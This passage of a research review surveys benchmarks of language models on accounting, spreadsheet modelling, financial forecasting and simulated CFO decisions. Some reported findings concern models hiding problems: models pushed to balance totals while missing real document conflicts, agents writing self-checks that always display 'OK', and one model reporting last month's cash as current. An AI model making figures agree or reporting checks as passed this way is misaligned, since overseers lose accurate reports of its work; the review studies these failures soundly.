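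In most of the errors, the model applied the wrong rule or basis. Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted money. GPT-5.6 Sol divided by too few room-nights because it excluded out-of-order rooms, although the method called for a fixed number. In seven cases, a model reached a correct intermediate result and later dropped or contradicted it.

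One of Mercor's ten public tasks shows how convincing such an answer can look. When a law firm pays costs for its clients and expects to recover them, those costs belong on its balance sheet as an asset. The task was to reconcile a firm's list of these costs with its general ledger and look for misclassified costs.

Muse Spark 1.1 found a balance of $0.00 in both places and reported that the balances matched. It also corrected the labels on three transactions worth $2,950 and concluded that the ledger needed no dollar adjustment. But the firm had recorded $23,500 of outside lawyers' fees as an expense when they should have been an asset. The balances matched because the fees were missing from both. The model had retrieved the lawyers' bills but never opened the document that made the fees recoverable. It met 11 of the 24 criteria.

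A tie-out would not have caught this error, because both zeros matched their sources. To find it, someone had to ask whether a zero balance made sense for a firm with those bills.

### How far to trust these scores

Another language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, marked the answers. Three experts tested its marking by independently marking 1,687 criteria from 120 attempts, and its marks matched the majority's on 97.1% of them. It was less accurate on GPT-5.6 Sol's work, where the experts judged that about 8% of the criteria it had marked as met were not met.

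Even a low rate of marking errors affects the stricter scores. The grader withheld credit for 21 of the 820 criteria that the experts considered met, or 2.6%. A perfect answer to a task with ten criteria passes only if the grader marks all ten as met. If the grader's errors were independent, it would wrongly fail about 23% of perfect answers, and it would pass eight perfect answers in a row only about one time in eight. Pass^8 may therefore understate consistency, although the grader probably judges similar answers similarly, so its errors are probably not independent, and it also gave some credit that models had not earned. Even with these errors, a perfectly consistent model would have passed about 77% of its attempts at the tasks it could do, while Fable 5 passed about 47%, so marking errors can't explain most of the variation.

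The choice of tasks matters more. The experts originally wrote 599 tasks, but leading models did so well that the scores barely separated them. Benchek and colleagues then kept the companies and tasks on which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored lowest. The 56.4% therefore measures performance on hard tasks and is weak evidence of how models would handle an ordinary month-end. Mercor generalizes too far when it says the best models complete just over half of the work a professional would.

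These tasks were hard for models but apparently not for accountants. As a quality check, independent experts who had never seen the tasks solved 20 of them from scratch. Their answers matched the official ones on 19 tasks and on 273 of 276 criteria. The gap is large, although the sample is small and the check was not designed to compare people with models.

The test also leaves out tax, audit, consolidation and foreign-currency work. Benchek and colleagues removed 24 tasks where the right response was to refuse or ask a question, so the scores don't measure whether a model does either when it should.

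Mercor and Ramp both have commercial interests in this subject. Ramp sells an AI product for accountants. Mercor licenses training data written by the same network of experts, so it stands to gain if AI developers decide that their models need more accounting-specific training, which Benchek and colleagues recommend. Most of the tasks are private, so developers cannot train on them, but outsiders cannot check them either.

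Newer models have higher scores. By November 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Gemini 4 Argon at 71.5%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 70.4%, with margins of error of nearly five points either way. These scores are not directly comparable with July's because the test has changed. According to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, it now has 100 tasks, averages four attempts and penalises answers that hedge between several possibilities. The penalty can only lower scores, but the change of tasks could have raised or lowered them.

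Some of the rise is probably real progress. But Mercor reports that the best models still fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try. It also reports that when models attempt each task more times, they solve more tasks at least once but fewer on every attempt.

### From invoices to a balance sheet

Before anyone can reconcile accounts, someone must turn invoices, bank statements and contracts into journal entries, which record each transaction as equal debits and credits across two or more accounts. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on this step. Each model received a bundle of documents for an invented business, some of them irrelevant, along with the business's opening balances. It had to write the journal entries, cite the documents behind each one and produce the closing balance sheet. In 230 of the 710 bundles, the documents contradicted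 one another, and the model was supposed to report the contradiction.

In June 2026, GPT-5 did best of the six models tested on the ordinary bundles of documents, producing a fully correct balance sheet in 46.5% of cases. None of the six was among the strongest models of 2026, and GPT-5 ran at a low reasoning setting. The documents were clean text, without the smudged scans and missing pages that accountants deal with.

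Some language models can often identify the right amounts and accounts but then fail to total them correctly. Tumpati and colleagues scored both the balance sheet that each model wrote and the one that their own software computed from the model's journal entries. DeepSeek Chat's written balance sheets were correct 6.7% of the time, while those computed from its entries were correct 47.3% of the time. Three other models had gaps of 26 to 31 percentage points. A company can avoid this error by leaving the totals to its accounting software.

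Citations were harder to fix. In a smaller set of 143 bundles, Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries that had the right accounts and amount. Stronger instructions about citing reduced this by only 1.4 percentage points, whereas removing the irrelevant documents reduced it by 26.4 points. Five irrelevant documents also made the accounts nearly as inaccurate as thirty did. These results somewhat support giving a model only the ledger entries and invoices it needs, though the records were invented.

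Tumpati and colleagues then told models where their balance sheets disagreed with their own entries and let them revise once. This raised the share of correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points in the three models tested. But two of them became clearly worse at identifying contradictions in the documents. Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate fell by 52 points and Qwen 3 235B's by 17, probably because a message about totals encourages the model to make the figures agree, even when the right answer is that the documents conflict. An agent told to make the accounts balance could hide a real problem in the same way.

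### Building a spreadsheet from scratch

Budgets, cash forecasts and valuations are usually spreadsheets, and someone has to design the formulas as well as fill in the numbers. In October 2026, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues tested AI agents on this work with a benchmark called MBABench-2.0 (*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*). It has 101 tasks, the longest of which would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours. The agent receives instructions, assumptions and data, then builds the workbook and answers questions from it.

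Poeltl and colleagues tested 20 agents, each combining one of eight models with software such as a coding tool or an Excel add-in. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, passed 16% of the tasks. A workbook passed only if every answer was right and it met most of a long list of quality criteria, such as labelling units and keeping assumptions in one place. Some workbooks with correct numbers therefore failed.

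The agents did much better on accuracy alone. The top agents solved most of the easy tasks, and the most accurate agent got every answer right on 59% of the tasks of medium difficulty or above and on 45% of the hardest. These scores come from a fixed comparison with the correct answers, so they don't depend on a language model's judgement. But each agent tried each task only once, so the scores don't measure consistency, and there are no human scores for comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models did best, helped to fund the work, but all the tasks and solutions are public for others to check.

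In one task, an agent must forecast a company's accounts for each of 3,653 days, value the company and answer 130 questions. The answers depend on one another. If the agent fails to deduct a $100 expense from cash on one day, the cash balance is wrong on every later day.

Only one agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Cowork, answered all 130 questions correctly. Seven others made the same mistake on a question that asked for the cash-flow movement in share capital and paid-in capital. They gave the balance, 933.6 million, instead of the movement, 26.4 million. Different agents can misread a question in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it appears to be.

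Poeltl and colleagues sorted all the attempts with wrong answers by cause:

| Cause | Share of attempts with wrong answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | The company paid staff every two weeks, and the agent paid a full month's salary each time. |
| Missing professional judgement | 28% | The agent compared a gross profit that included other income with a budget figure that excluded it. |
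| Faulty delivery | 15% | The agent built the workbook but left every answer cell blank. |
| Wrongly built model | 11% | The agent included 45 quarterly loan payments when there were 46. |
| No sense check | 2% | The share of customers using a product grew past 100%, which made the market about 50 times too large. |

The pattern was stronger among the 12 agents that used Claude or GPT models. Misreadings and missing judgement caused 85% of their faulty attempts, while errors in building or delivering the workbook caused 13%. For the eight agents with other models, the shares were 52% and 47%. Better models seem to avoid most technical errors, which leave visible signs such as blank cells and error messages. The remaining errors are harder to see because the formulas can be correct even when the agent has misunderstood the task.

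This may also explain why changing the software around a model had uneven effects. In MBABench-2.0, GPT-6 Astra's pass rate differed greatly between Codex and ChatGPT, but for most commercial software the accuracy of the numbers hardly changed. In APEX-Accounting, special accounting software modelled on Ramp's own raised scores by only 1.2 percentage points on average. Databricks got a much larger gain by converting old, badly scanned pages to clean text. Software apparently helps much more with making documents readable and workbooks tidy than with choosing the right accounting treatment.

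The agents often added checks to their own workbooks, but many of these checks could not have caught an error. In one task, GPT-6 Astra in Codex set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest values from those years, which an average always does. In a workbook by Grok 4.6, a summary cell displayed "OK" if no checks were marked "FAIL". A broken check showed an error code instead of "FAIL", so the summary still displayed "OK". Poeltl and colleagues found the same kind of fault in dozens of workbooks.

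## How reliable are their financial forecasts?

In the studies below, language models correctly predicted the direction of company earnings about 60% of the time, and whether a share would beat the market about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Some of the success on past data may come from memorised results, because a model trained on text from 2023 has training data that covers what happened in 2020. The studies also look at listed companies from the outside, and none of them tests the sales, cash and budget forecasts that a finance team makes for its own company.

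### Predicting whether earnings will rise

In an early study, *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo companies' balance sheets and income statements and asked whether each company's earnings would rise or fall the next year. They removed the companies' names, replaced the years with labels and put every statement into the same format. The model saw no text about the businesses.

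The wording of the request made a large difference. A simple request gave 52% correct answers. Telling the model to work as an analyst would, by noting trends, calculating ratios and interpreting them before it answered, raised this to 60%. These are the results for the 39,533 cases from 1983 to 2021 that also had analysts' forecasts:

| Method | Correct direction |
|---|---|
| Assume last year's change repeats | 49% |
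| GPT-4 Turbo, simple request | 52% |
| Analysts, within a month of the results | 53% |
| Analysts, four to six months after the results | 57% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, step-by-step request | 60% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the analysts, because they forecast an amount and Kim and colleagues converted the median forecast into a rise or a fall. A forecast can be close to the actual amount and still count as wrong if the two fall on opposite sides of last year's figure.

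On the full sample of 150,678 cases, GPT-4 Turbo got 60.3% right, about the same as a small neural network retrained each year on the previous five years of accounts, which got 60.5%. A logistic regression, a simpler statistical model, got 52.9%. A company that already had a good statistical forecast would therefore have gained little from replacing it with the language model's, although Kim and colleagues found that the predictions of GPT-4 Turbo and the neural network each held some information that the other lacked.

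The model's stated confidence was a weak guide to which predictions were right. The most confident quarter of answers were right 62.4% of the time, only about 2.6 percentage points more often than the least confident quarter. The choice of model mattered more. In a random fifth of the sample, the older GPT-3.5 got 52.3% right, against 61.1% for GPT-4 Turbo and 59.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three are now old, so these scores don't show how accurate current models are.

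### A model may remember the answer

Researchers usually test a forecasting method by running it on past years and comparing its forecasts with what happened. This test can overstate a language model's accuracy because the model's training data may include the outcomes, a problem called look-ahead bias. It can occur even if the researcher gives the model only data that was available at the time.

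*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found that GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, could recall the S&P 500's exact closing level on certain past dates and unemployment rates to a tenth of a percentage point. When told to ignore everything after 2010 and predict whether American economic growth would exceed 2.5% in a given quarter, it was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and still right 98.0% of the time for later quarters covered by its training data. For quarters after its training data ended, accuracy fell to 40%. That figure is very rough because it covers fewer than ten quarters, but a drop from 98% is unlikely to be due to chance.

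Hiding the company's name often failed too. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the names, numbers, places and dates from a transcript of managers discussing results with investors. GPT-4o still identified the company as the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the period as the first quarter of 2018. It recognised every disguised transcript from Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

They also argue, on theoretical grounds, that a researcher can't separate skill from memory just by examining a model's output. The researcher wants to know what the model would have predicted if its training had stopped before the event, but only has the answer of a model that was also trained on later data. If later knowledge could change that answer, a correct prediction could come from either skill or recall. Even a wrong prediction proves little, since the model may be imitating a forecaster of the time.

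The argument applies only to some tasks. To identify them, Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened later. An analyst copying revenue from a 2007 report would give the same answer, but one judging whether a 2007 article about housing is optimistic would probably answer differently after learning about the 2008 crash.

Kim and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 was relying on memory of the companies or events. When asked to name the company behind a set of anonymous accounts, it was right 0.07% of the time and mostly guessed famous firms such as Tesla and Amazon. Its predictions were unusually bad in 2008, 2009 and 2020, when knowledge of the financial crisis or the pandemic should have helped. They also had it predict earnings for 2023, after its training data ended. It got 59.0% right, and the neural network got 59.1%.

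Lopez-Lira and colleagues would not accept this as proof. A model that cannot name a company may still recognise an industry or a phase of the economy, and they argue that researchers can't use small samples from after the cut-off to tell skill from undetected memory. They cite a study in which altering the financial statements reduced a model's accuracy to chance. Levy's *Caution Ahead* (2026) also attributes much of AI's apparent superiority in accounting research to how the models are built and tested.

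The neural network's results are the best reason to take GPT-4's 60% accuracy seriously. The network was trained only on earlier accounts, so it could not have memorised the outcomes, yet it was as accurate as GPT-4 and did badly in the same years. GPT-4 could therefore have reached 60% without memorising the outcomes, although nobody can rule out that it did memorise them. The evidence for GPT-4 is much weaker when the input is text, because text reveals more about the company and the date.

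### Measuring what a model remembers

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, try to detect the effect of the memory rather than remove it. Their paper first appeared in December 2025, and a June 2026 revision changed how they measure memory. They now give the model only a company and a date, and ask whether the share rose or fell that day. The model must answer "up", "down" or "unknown".

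Gao and colleagues take the probabilities that the model gives these answers and add up the two that commit to a direction:

recall score = probability of "up" + probability of "down"

The recall score is near one when the model gives a definite answer and near zero when it answers "unknown". On 29 July 2020, for example, Kodak's shares rose by as much as 318% after news of a government loan to make drug ingredients. Given only the company and the date, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B put the probability of "up" at about 0.9999. In 7,806 queries about dates in 2024, after the model's training data ended, every recall score was below 0.0001.

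The next step is to see whether this memory gets into forecasts made from real input, such as a news headline. Gao and colleagues write the forecast as:

forecast = what the evidence supports + γ × L × surprise

The surprise is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted at the time. L is how strongly the model remembers that company and date, estimated by the recall score, and γ is how much the model's memories affect its forecasts. Both lie between zero and one. If either is zero, the forecast contains no leaked information, and if both are one, it equals the outcome. Leakage multiplies the expected squared error by (1 − γL)², so with γ at 0.5 and L at 1, the error is a quarter of what it would be without leakage.

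Researchers can't observe γ directly. But if memory is leaking into the forecasts, they should predict outcomes better where recall is strong. The test therefore fits this equation to past data:

outcome = a × forecast + b × recall score + c × (forecast × recall score) + error

A positive c indicates look-ahead bias. Gao and colleagues applied the test to two kinds of forecast by Llama 3.3 70B. In one, the model rated a headline as good, neutral or bad for a company's shares. In the other, it read the start of an earnings call and predicted whether the company would raise or cut its capital spending (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and machines).

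| | Next-day share return | Capital spending two quarters later |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the model could have remembered | 91,357 headlines, 2012–2023 | 106,994 company-quarters, 2006–2020 |
| Outcome when the forecast is one point higher | +0.21 percentage points | +0.55% of assets |
| Extra effect at a recall score of one (c) | +0.16 percentage points | +0.51% of assets |
| Outcome when the forecast is one point higher, after the cut-off | +0.44 percentage points | +0.23% of assets |

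(One point is the step from "neutral" to "good" for a headline, and from "no change" to "significantly increase" for capital spending.)

Both values of c are positive and statistically significant, though the value for capital spending is barely so. However, much of the predictive power remains when the recall score is zero. A good headline was then still associated with a return 0.14 percentage points higher, two-thirds of the average effect, compared with 0.30 points higher at a score of one.

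Recall was rare for capital spending, with only 2% of cases scoring above 0.5. The average recall score peaked at about 0.05 in 2020, and at that level memory would add less than 0.03 to an effect of 0.55. The effect was less than half as large after the cut-off, but memory may not be the reason. With only three quarters of data from that period, Gao and colleagues couldn't adjust for lasting differences between companies. They adjusted for differences between industries instead, so the two effects aren't directly comparable.

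Gao and colleagues also point out that c was no longer significant after the cut-off, as their theory predicts. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the recall scores were by then all practically zero, leaving almost no variation from which to estimate c. Another explanation for the earlier result is that models remember days with heavy news coverage, and headlines may be more closely related to share prices on those days.

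Llama's recall predicted returns without any headline, but only on days with higher recall scores, which is the better evidence that memory matters. Gao and colleagues claim only to detect the bias, not to measure its size. The forecasts kept some predictive value on data the model had never seen, which a user would care about most.

### Why filtering has not solved the problem

If recall can be detected, discarding the forecasts that depend on it seems natural. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried this in *MemGuard-Alpha* with seven small models and 50 large American companies, using data from 2019 to mid-2024. Their filter relied on membership inference, which uses a model's probabilities to estimate whether a text was in the model's training data. The first version of Gao and colleagues' test also used a measure of this kind, according to the abstract of *A Test of Lookahead Bias in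 LLM Forecasts* (2026).

Roy and colleagues tested whether the scores could identify which of the seven models had a given date in their training data. Some models produce higher scores than others on any text. After the researchers adjusted for this, the method did little or no better than guessing, with results between 0.487 and 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Before the adjustment, the best result was 0.99, mostly because of these general differences between the models.

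The first version of the paper, in March 2026, reported that filtering improved a trading strategy's risk-adjusted return by 49%. The second version withdraws the claim. Roy and colleagues had deducted trading costs from the comparison strategies but not from their own. They had also treated trading dates about three weeks apart as consecutive days, which inflated the results by a factor of about 4.5. In more than half of the cases, the filter had removed nothing.

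With these errors corrected, no filter did better than using all the forecasts, and dropping the weakest of the seven models worked better than any filter. The experiment covered 277 trading days and would have needed about 862 to rule out a modest benefit. Its models were also far smaller than those companies use. Still, such a filter can't be relied on to fix a flawed test on old data.

Researchers disagree about how much look-ahead bias inflates results in general. According to Roy and colleagues, *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) found that the returns of a strategy based on a DeepSeek model fell by about 22 percentage points after the model's training cut-off. They also describe a study in which models trained only on text from before each forecast earned similar returns, for the risk taken, to a much larger ordinary model. That study concluded that the bias is modest in predicting returns from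 news.

### A live test on Spanish shares

A forecast recorded before the event avoids the problem. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) tested forecasts this way from April 2025 to January 2026 in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*. The paper is working paper 96 of the CNMV, Spain's securities regulator, where both work, but the views in it are their own.

On the first trading day of each month, researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 shares in the Ibex 35, Spain's main share index, by how likely each was to beat the index that month. They then simulated buying the five highest-scoring shares and betting against the five lowest.

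They asked in three ways. The first was a simple question of the sort a casual investor might type. The second was a structured request that prescribed twelve measures, such as the ratio of share price to earnings, and the weight of each. In the third, which they call chain-of-thought, a person went through the answers to the structured request and had the model correct errors and outdated figures. Averaged over the four systems, the results were:

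| Request | Shares classified correctly | Monthly return above the index |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 55.4% | 0.35% |
| Structured | 57.9% | 2.24% |
| Structured, with human correction | 57.1% | 3.04% |

Human correction did not raise the proportion of correct classifications, although the returns look impressive. The test also covered only ten months. Each system made 350 predictions with each type of request, which would leave a margin of error of about five percentage points either way if share prices moved independently of one another. They don't, so the real margin is wider. ChatGPT's monthly accuracy with the structured request ranged from 34% to 71%. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk themselves urge caution about individual figures.

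The comparison with the index doesn't show how much the language models contributed. The structured request contained a complete formula for choosing shares, and a spreadsheet applying that formula to correct data might have earned as much or more. The paper doesn't include that comparison, and it doesn't mention deducting trading costs, although the simulated portfolio changed every month. The human corrections sometimes continued after the first trading day, so the reviewers had to disregard anything they had learned since that day.

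The models often made elementary errors. One used the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a German company, for the Spanish travel-technology company Amadeus. Another combined 2025 earnings with a 2024 share price. Some treated a low price relative to earnings as a bad sign, although the formula counted it as a good one. One gave every bank a score of 0.85. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk do not report an error rate. They saw fewer errors as the models improved, but the same kinds were still appearing in January 2026.

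They also tested whether official company filings helped, and conclude that filings increased accuracy. Their figures support this mainly for the simple question. The headline averages are hard to compare, because Gemini's free version could not accept attachments and DeepSeek often failed to read long ones. For ChatGPT and Perplexity alone, the paper's figures work out like this:

| Request | Correct, without filings | Correct, with filings | Monthly return, without filings | Monthly return, with filings |
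|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 56.0% | 59.0% | −0.1% | 1.8% |
| Structured | 58.9% | 58.9% | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| Structured, with human correction | 57.5% | 57.5% | 3.3% | 2.9% |

When DeepSeek was included, using filings lowered the returns for both kinds of structured request. Even the gain for the simple question may not come from the filings, because Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk averaged a score based on the filings with the original score. Averaging two noisy answers can improve a prediction whatever documents the second one is based on.

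### A company's own sales, cash and budget

None of these studies compares a model's forecasts with managers' own, or tests how accurately a model forecasts next month's sales or cash from a company's internal records. Their accuracy rates therefore don't show whether a model would do that kind of forecasting well or badly.

Next month's cash is in some ways much easier to forecast than next year's earnings or next month's share price, because the finance team knows the payroll date, the rent, the loan repayments and the unpaid customer invoices. In other ways it is harder, because the team needs both an amount and a date. Correctly predicting whether cash will rise or fall is little help if a customer pays £200,000 two weeks late. A model can also spoil the forecast by making the errors described earlier, such as reading the wrong period or misunderstanding an instruction.

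Llama's forecasts of capital spending, the measure closest to a company's own planning, had some value after the cut-off. But the model based them on what managers had told investors, and a finance team would already know the plans behind those remarks.

Using a company's private accounts does not prevent look-ahead bias either. A restaurant chain's sales ledger is probably not in a model's training data, but information about the pandemic is. A current model given the chain's sales up to February 2020 may therefore forecast a collapse that nobody at the company foresaw. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite earlier work in which Llama models listed COVID-19 when assessing companies' risks for a period before the pandemic began.

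### A backtest for a finance team

A backtest runs a forecasting method on periods whose results are already known. With a language model, those periods should fall after its training data ended, so that it has not already seen the results. Sarkar and Vafa (2024) discuss the limits of prompting as a fix for this problem and point to models trained only on text from before the period under study, but a finance team would rarely have one good enough for its work. Forecasting each month before it happens is safer still. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) tests models this way on economic statistics before they are published.

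Before starting, the team should settle on the model version, the wording of the request and the data. For a forecast of April's sales made on 31 March, the model should get the ledger as it stood that day, without later corrections. If April has already passed, the team should turn off web search. The files should not include an April board paper or a revised budget. Because a model can give different answers to the same request, the team might run each forecast five times and use the median, if it decides to do so in advance.

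The team also needs a naive forecast, which is one made by a simple rule that requires no judgement. For seasonal sales, the figure for the same month last year is a good choice. The comparison should also include any forecasting method the company already has.

Each forecast should come with a range. The actual figure should fall inside a model's 80% range about eight times in ten. The share of actual figures that fall inside the range is called the coverage. A range for the naive forecast can be based on its past errors. In this invented example, 80% of those errors were no more than £33,000, so the 80% range is the forecast plus or minus £33,000.

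| Sales, £000 | Actual | Model's forecast (80% range) | Same month last year (80% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 510 | 500 (488–512) | 490 (457–523) |
| May | 480 | 495 (483–507) | 470 (437–503) |
| June | 530 | 520 (508–532) | 500 (467–533) |
| July | 495 | 510 (498–522) | 485 (452–518) |
| August | 450 | 490 (478–502) | 440 (407–473) |
| September | 540 | 525 (513–537) | 505 (472–538) |

The simplest measure of accuracy is the average error, ignoring whether each forecast was too high or too low. The model's errors were £10,000, £15,000, £10,000, £15,000, £40,000 and £15,000, an average of £17,500. The naive forecast's errors averaged £19,200. The difference of £1,700 a month is no real evidence that the model is better, because each method was closer in three of the six months.

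The result is clearer for the ranges. Only two of the six actual figures fell inside the model's 80% ranges, compared with five of six for the naive forecast. If each of the model's ranges had an 80% chance of containing the actual figure and the months were independent, two or fewer figures would fall inside less than 2% of the time. The team should not use those ranges to decide, for example, how much cash to hold in reserve. It could build wider ranges from the model's past errors, as it did for the naive forecast, and test them on later months.

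A slightly better baseline adjusts last year's figures for growth. Suppose sales had been running 4% above the previous year before April. Adding 4% to each of last year's figures would have cut the average error to £8,500, less than half the model's. The growth rate has to come from data available on 31 March, because choosing the rate that best fits April to September would reintroduce look-ahead bias through the baseline.

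Six months of forecasts can reveal very bad ranges, but they can't show which of two similarly accurate methods is better. The team can learn faster by forecasting several branches or product lines each month, although one bad month for the economy may affect all of them. Models can also change during a test, as they did in the CNMV study. When a supplier replaces a model, the old results no longer describe the tool in use, and the team needs to test the new version on months after its training cut-off.

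## How good is their advice on financial decisions?

A language model can give bad advice even when every figure it uses is right. In a simulation from March 2026, eleven models each acted as CFO of a lender, and only 16% of their runs kept the company solvent for eleven years. Two finance professionals both kept it solvent that long. The simulation's rules favour anyone who raises a lot of money early, so the gap is a poor measure of how well a model would advise a real company, and the ways the models failed are more informative.

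### Why correct figures are not enough

In the example of the manufacturer's £300,000 machine, the model advised waiting until February to buy it because buying in November would leave £150,000 in the bank at the end of December, below the budget's £250,000 minimum. We assume here that every figure is right.

The advice still depends on an objective that nobody stated, which is to keep at least £250,000 in the bank. If the company needs the machine to win a large contract before Christmas, it may be worth falling below that minimum for a few weeks. The CFO also has to know where the minimum comes from. A board can waive its own target, but if the figure comes from a loan contract, falling below it may let the lender demand early repayment.

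The model compared only buying the machine now and buying it later. Leasing it for £9,000 a month from November would cost £18,000 by the end of December and leave £432,000 in the bank.

Some relevant facts may not be in the records. Suppose in early October the purchasing manager met the company's steel supplier and agreed to pay bills after 90 days instead of 60. The company buys £120,000 of steel a month, so October's bill is now due in January instead of December. Even if the company buys the machine, it will have £270,000 in cash at the end of December, so it no longer has a reason to wait. If nobody updates the supplier's payment terms in the accounting system, the ledger will show no sign of the change until the usual payment is missing in December.

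A stronger model has no access to an unwritten agreement, but it can prompt the CFO to check whether payment terms have changed. The CFO can also tell the model to list the assumptions that, if false, would reverse its recommendation. Here the list should include the steel supplier's payment terms, which the CFO could confirm with one phone call.

### Eleven years as CFO of a simulated lender

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes EnterpriseArena, which tests models on a long series of decisions. Each model runs the finances of a consumer lender that starts with $15 million in cash, no debt and 5,000 borrowers with an average loan of $10,000. The simulation lasts 132 months, but if cash falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero.

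Economic conditions follow real data from January 2015 to December 2025. Han and colleagues hid the dates so a model could not use its memory of those years. The company's margins, customer growth and collections vary at random.

The model sees only part of this. Each month, it can make up to 20 requests to its staff, who can check the cash balance, fetch past internal documents, report past market data or build a cash forecast from the model's own assumptions. It must then close the books, try to raise money or wait. Closing the books is the only way to get accurate, up-to-date accounts, but it rules out raising money that month.

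Money can come from selling shares or from borrowing. The chance of selling shares successfully is:

chance of success = rate set by market conditions × 0.75ⁿ

Here n is the number of earlier share sales that succeeded, so after three, the chance of success is 42% of the market rate. Borrowing is more likely to succeed at first, but it adds interest and repayments. The chance of getting a loan starts to fall once debt exceeds half of equity (the shareholders' stake), and it reaches zero when debt is about 1.17 times equity. Even a successful request brings only 70% to 100% of the amount requested, one to six months later, so a model that requests funding when cash is nearly gone will often be too late.

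Runs that survive receive this score:

score = 5 × revenue in the last twelve months + cash − $5,000 × number of staff requests

These are the results for the two professionals and eight of the eleven models:

| | Runs survived | Average score, $m | Money raised, $m | Months closing the books | Months waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance professionals | 100% | 152.2 | 207.1 | 94.3% | 2.3% |
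| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 78.8 | 92.4 | 28.1% | 58.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 26.1 | 61.9 | 10.0% | 82.9% |
| GLM-5 | 20% | 29.2 | 73.0 | 9.7% | 82.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 20.0 | 31.3 | 26.4% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | 16.0 | 25.9 | 0.0% | 94.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 20% | 16.1 | 26.7 | 17.0% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0% | 0.0 | 5.5 | 14.6% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.6% | 99.1% |

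The other three models never survived. The overall survival rate of 16% is consistent with nine survivals in 55 runs, or five runs per model. But Gemini's 50% rate isn't possible with five runs, and the spread of its scores suggests it had only two, one of which survived.

Han and colleagues stress that larger models did not reliably do better, since Qwen3.5-9B beat a model from the same family more than 40 times its size. The smaller model survived four of its five runs and the larger survived only one, but a gap that wide would arise about 20% of the time even if the two were equally good. Some runs also went much better than the averages suggest. GLM-5's average of $29.2 million comes from one surviving run worth about $146 million, close to the professionals' average, and four runs worth nothing.

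### How the simulated companies ran out of cash

Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when conditions worsened. The professionals had built up their cash in the first 20 months, but most models still had little more than they started with, and many had hardly tried to raise cash.

GPT-5.4 began one run well, making nine requests in the first month and calculating that the company had generated only $170,000 from operations over the past year while new lending had used up $52.1 million. It concluded that the company needed slower growth or new money to survive. It then ran a cash forecast with the default assumptions, although it had identified that the forecast's 6% lending rate didn't match market rates. After the forecast showed cash rising to $30.6 million, the model never returned to the problem.

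Later in the run, the model stopped checking the balance. In month 58, with $0.55 million left, it described cash as healthy at $6.3 million, which was the previous month's figure. The company failed a month later. A reviewer who checked the $6.3 million against the previous month's report would have found a match, so they would also have had to check the date.

Qwen3.5-397B failed differently, by forecasting repeatedly without acting. In one run it made 25 cash forecasts between months 1 and 17 but never opened the company's financial documents. It kept assuming 3% lending growth while the loan book shrank from $29.3 million to $27.5 million. It did not request funding until month 33, with $261,000 left, and the company ran out of cash before any arrived.

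More information alone did not help much. DeepSeek-V3.1 made 4.8 staff requests a month and GPT-5.4 made 0.8, but both models' companies lasted 43 months on average. No model averaged close to the limit of 20 requests a month, so the limit probably didn't hold them back.

### Is the comparison with people fair?

One of the two professionals had more than 8 years' experience in company finance, and the other had more than 14. They appear to be the same two people who had checked the simulator's results for Han and colleagues, so they may already have known how its companies tended to run out of cash. They could also remember earlier months, while the models had only their saved notes because the simulator erased their conversations every month. Two people are too few to show how a typical CFO would do.

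A larger problem is that the score counts cash without subtracting debt or allowing for the new shares the company sold. The professionals raised $207.1 million on average and finished with $136.7 million in cash. That cash made up about 90% of their score, and the value placed on revenue made up about 10%. The score doesn't measure the return shareholders earned on the new money, which they would want to know in a real company.

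Han and colleagues don't report how a simple rule would score, although the professionals' approach was close to one. They made only four or five attempts to raise money, mostly early, and closed the books nearly every month. Under the published formula, the chance of selling shares doesn't depend on the amount requested. A rule such as requesting a very large sum until three requests succeed, then waiting, might have matched the professionals' results. If it did, the benchmark would mainly test whether a model works out that rule.

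GPT-5.4 waited in 99.1% of months, so it comes close to a do-nothing baseline. Its results show that a company in this simulation usually fails if its CFO does nothing, but not how much judgement a CFO needs to save it.

### Moving money between business units

In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested five models on CEO-Bench, a benchmark from June 2026. Each model acted as chief executive of invented companies with three to five business units, and had to decide which units to take money from, which to give it to and how much to move. It received the company's finances and past decisions, along with conflicting advice from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing.

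A program scored each plan on four equally weighted criteria: whether it weighed the conflicting advice, whether the amount moved suited the company's condition, whether it took account of earlier decisions, and whether it obeyed fixed limits, such as the smallest share a unit could receive.

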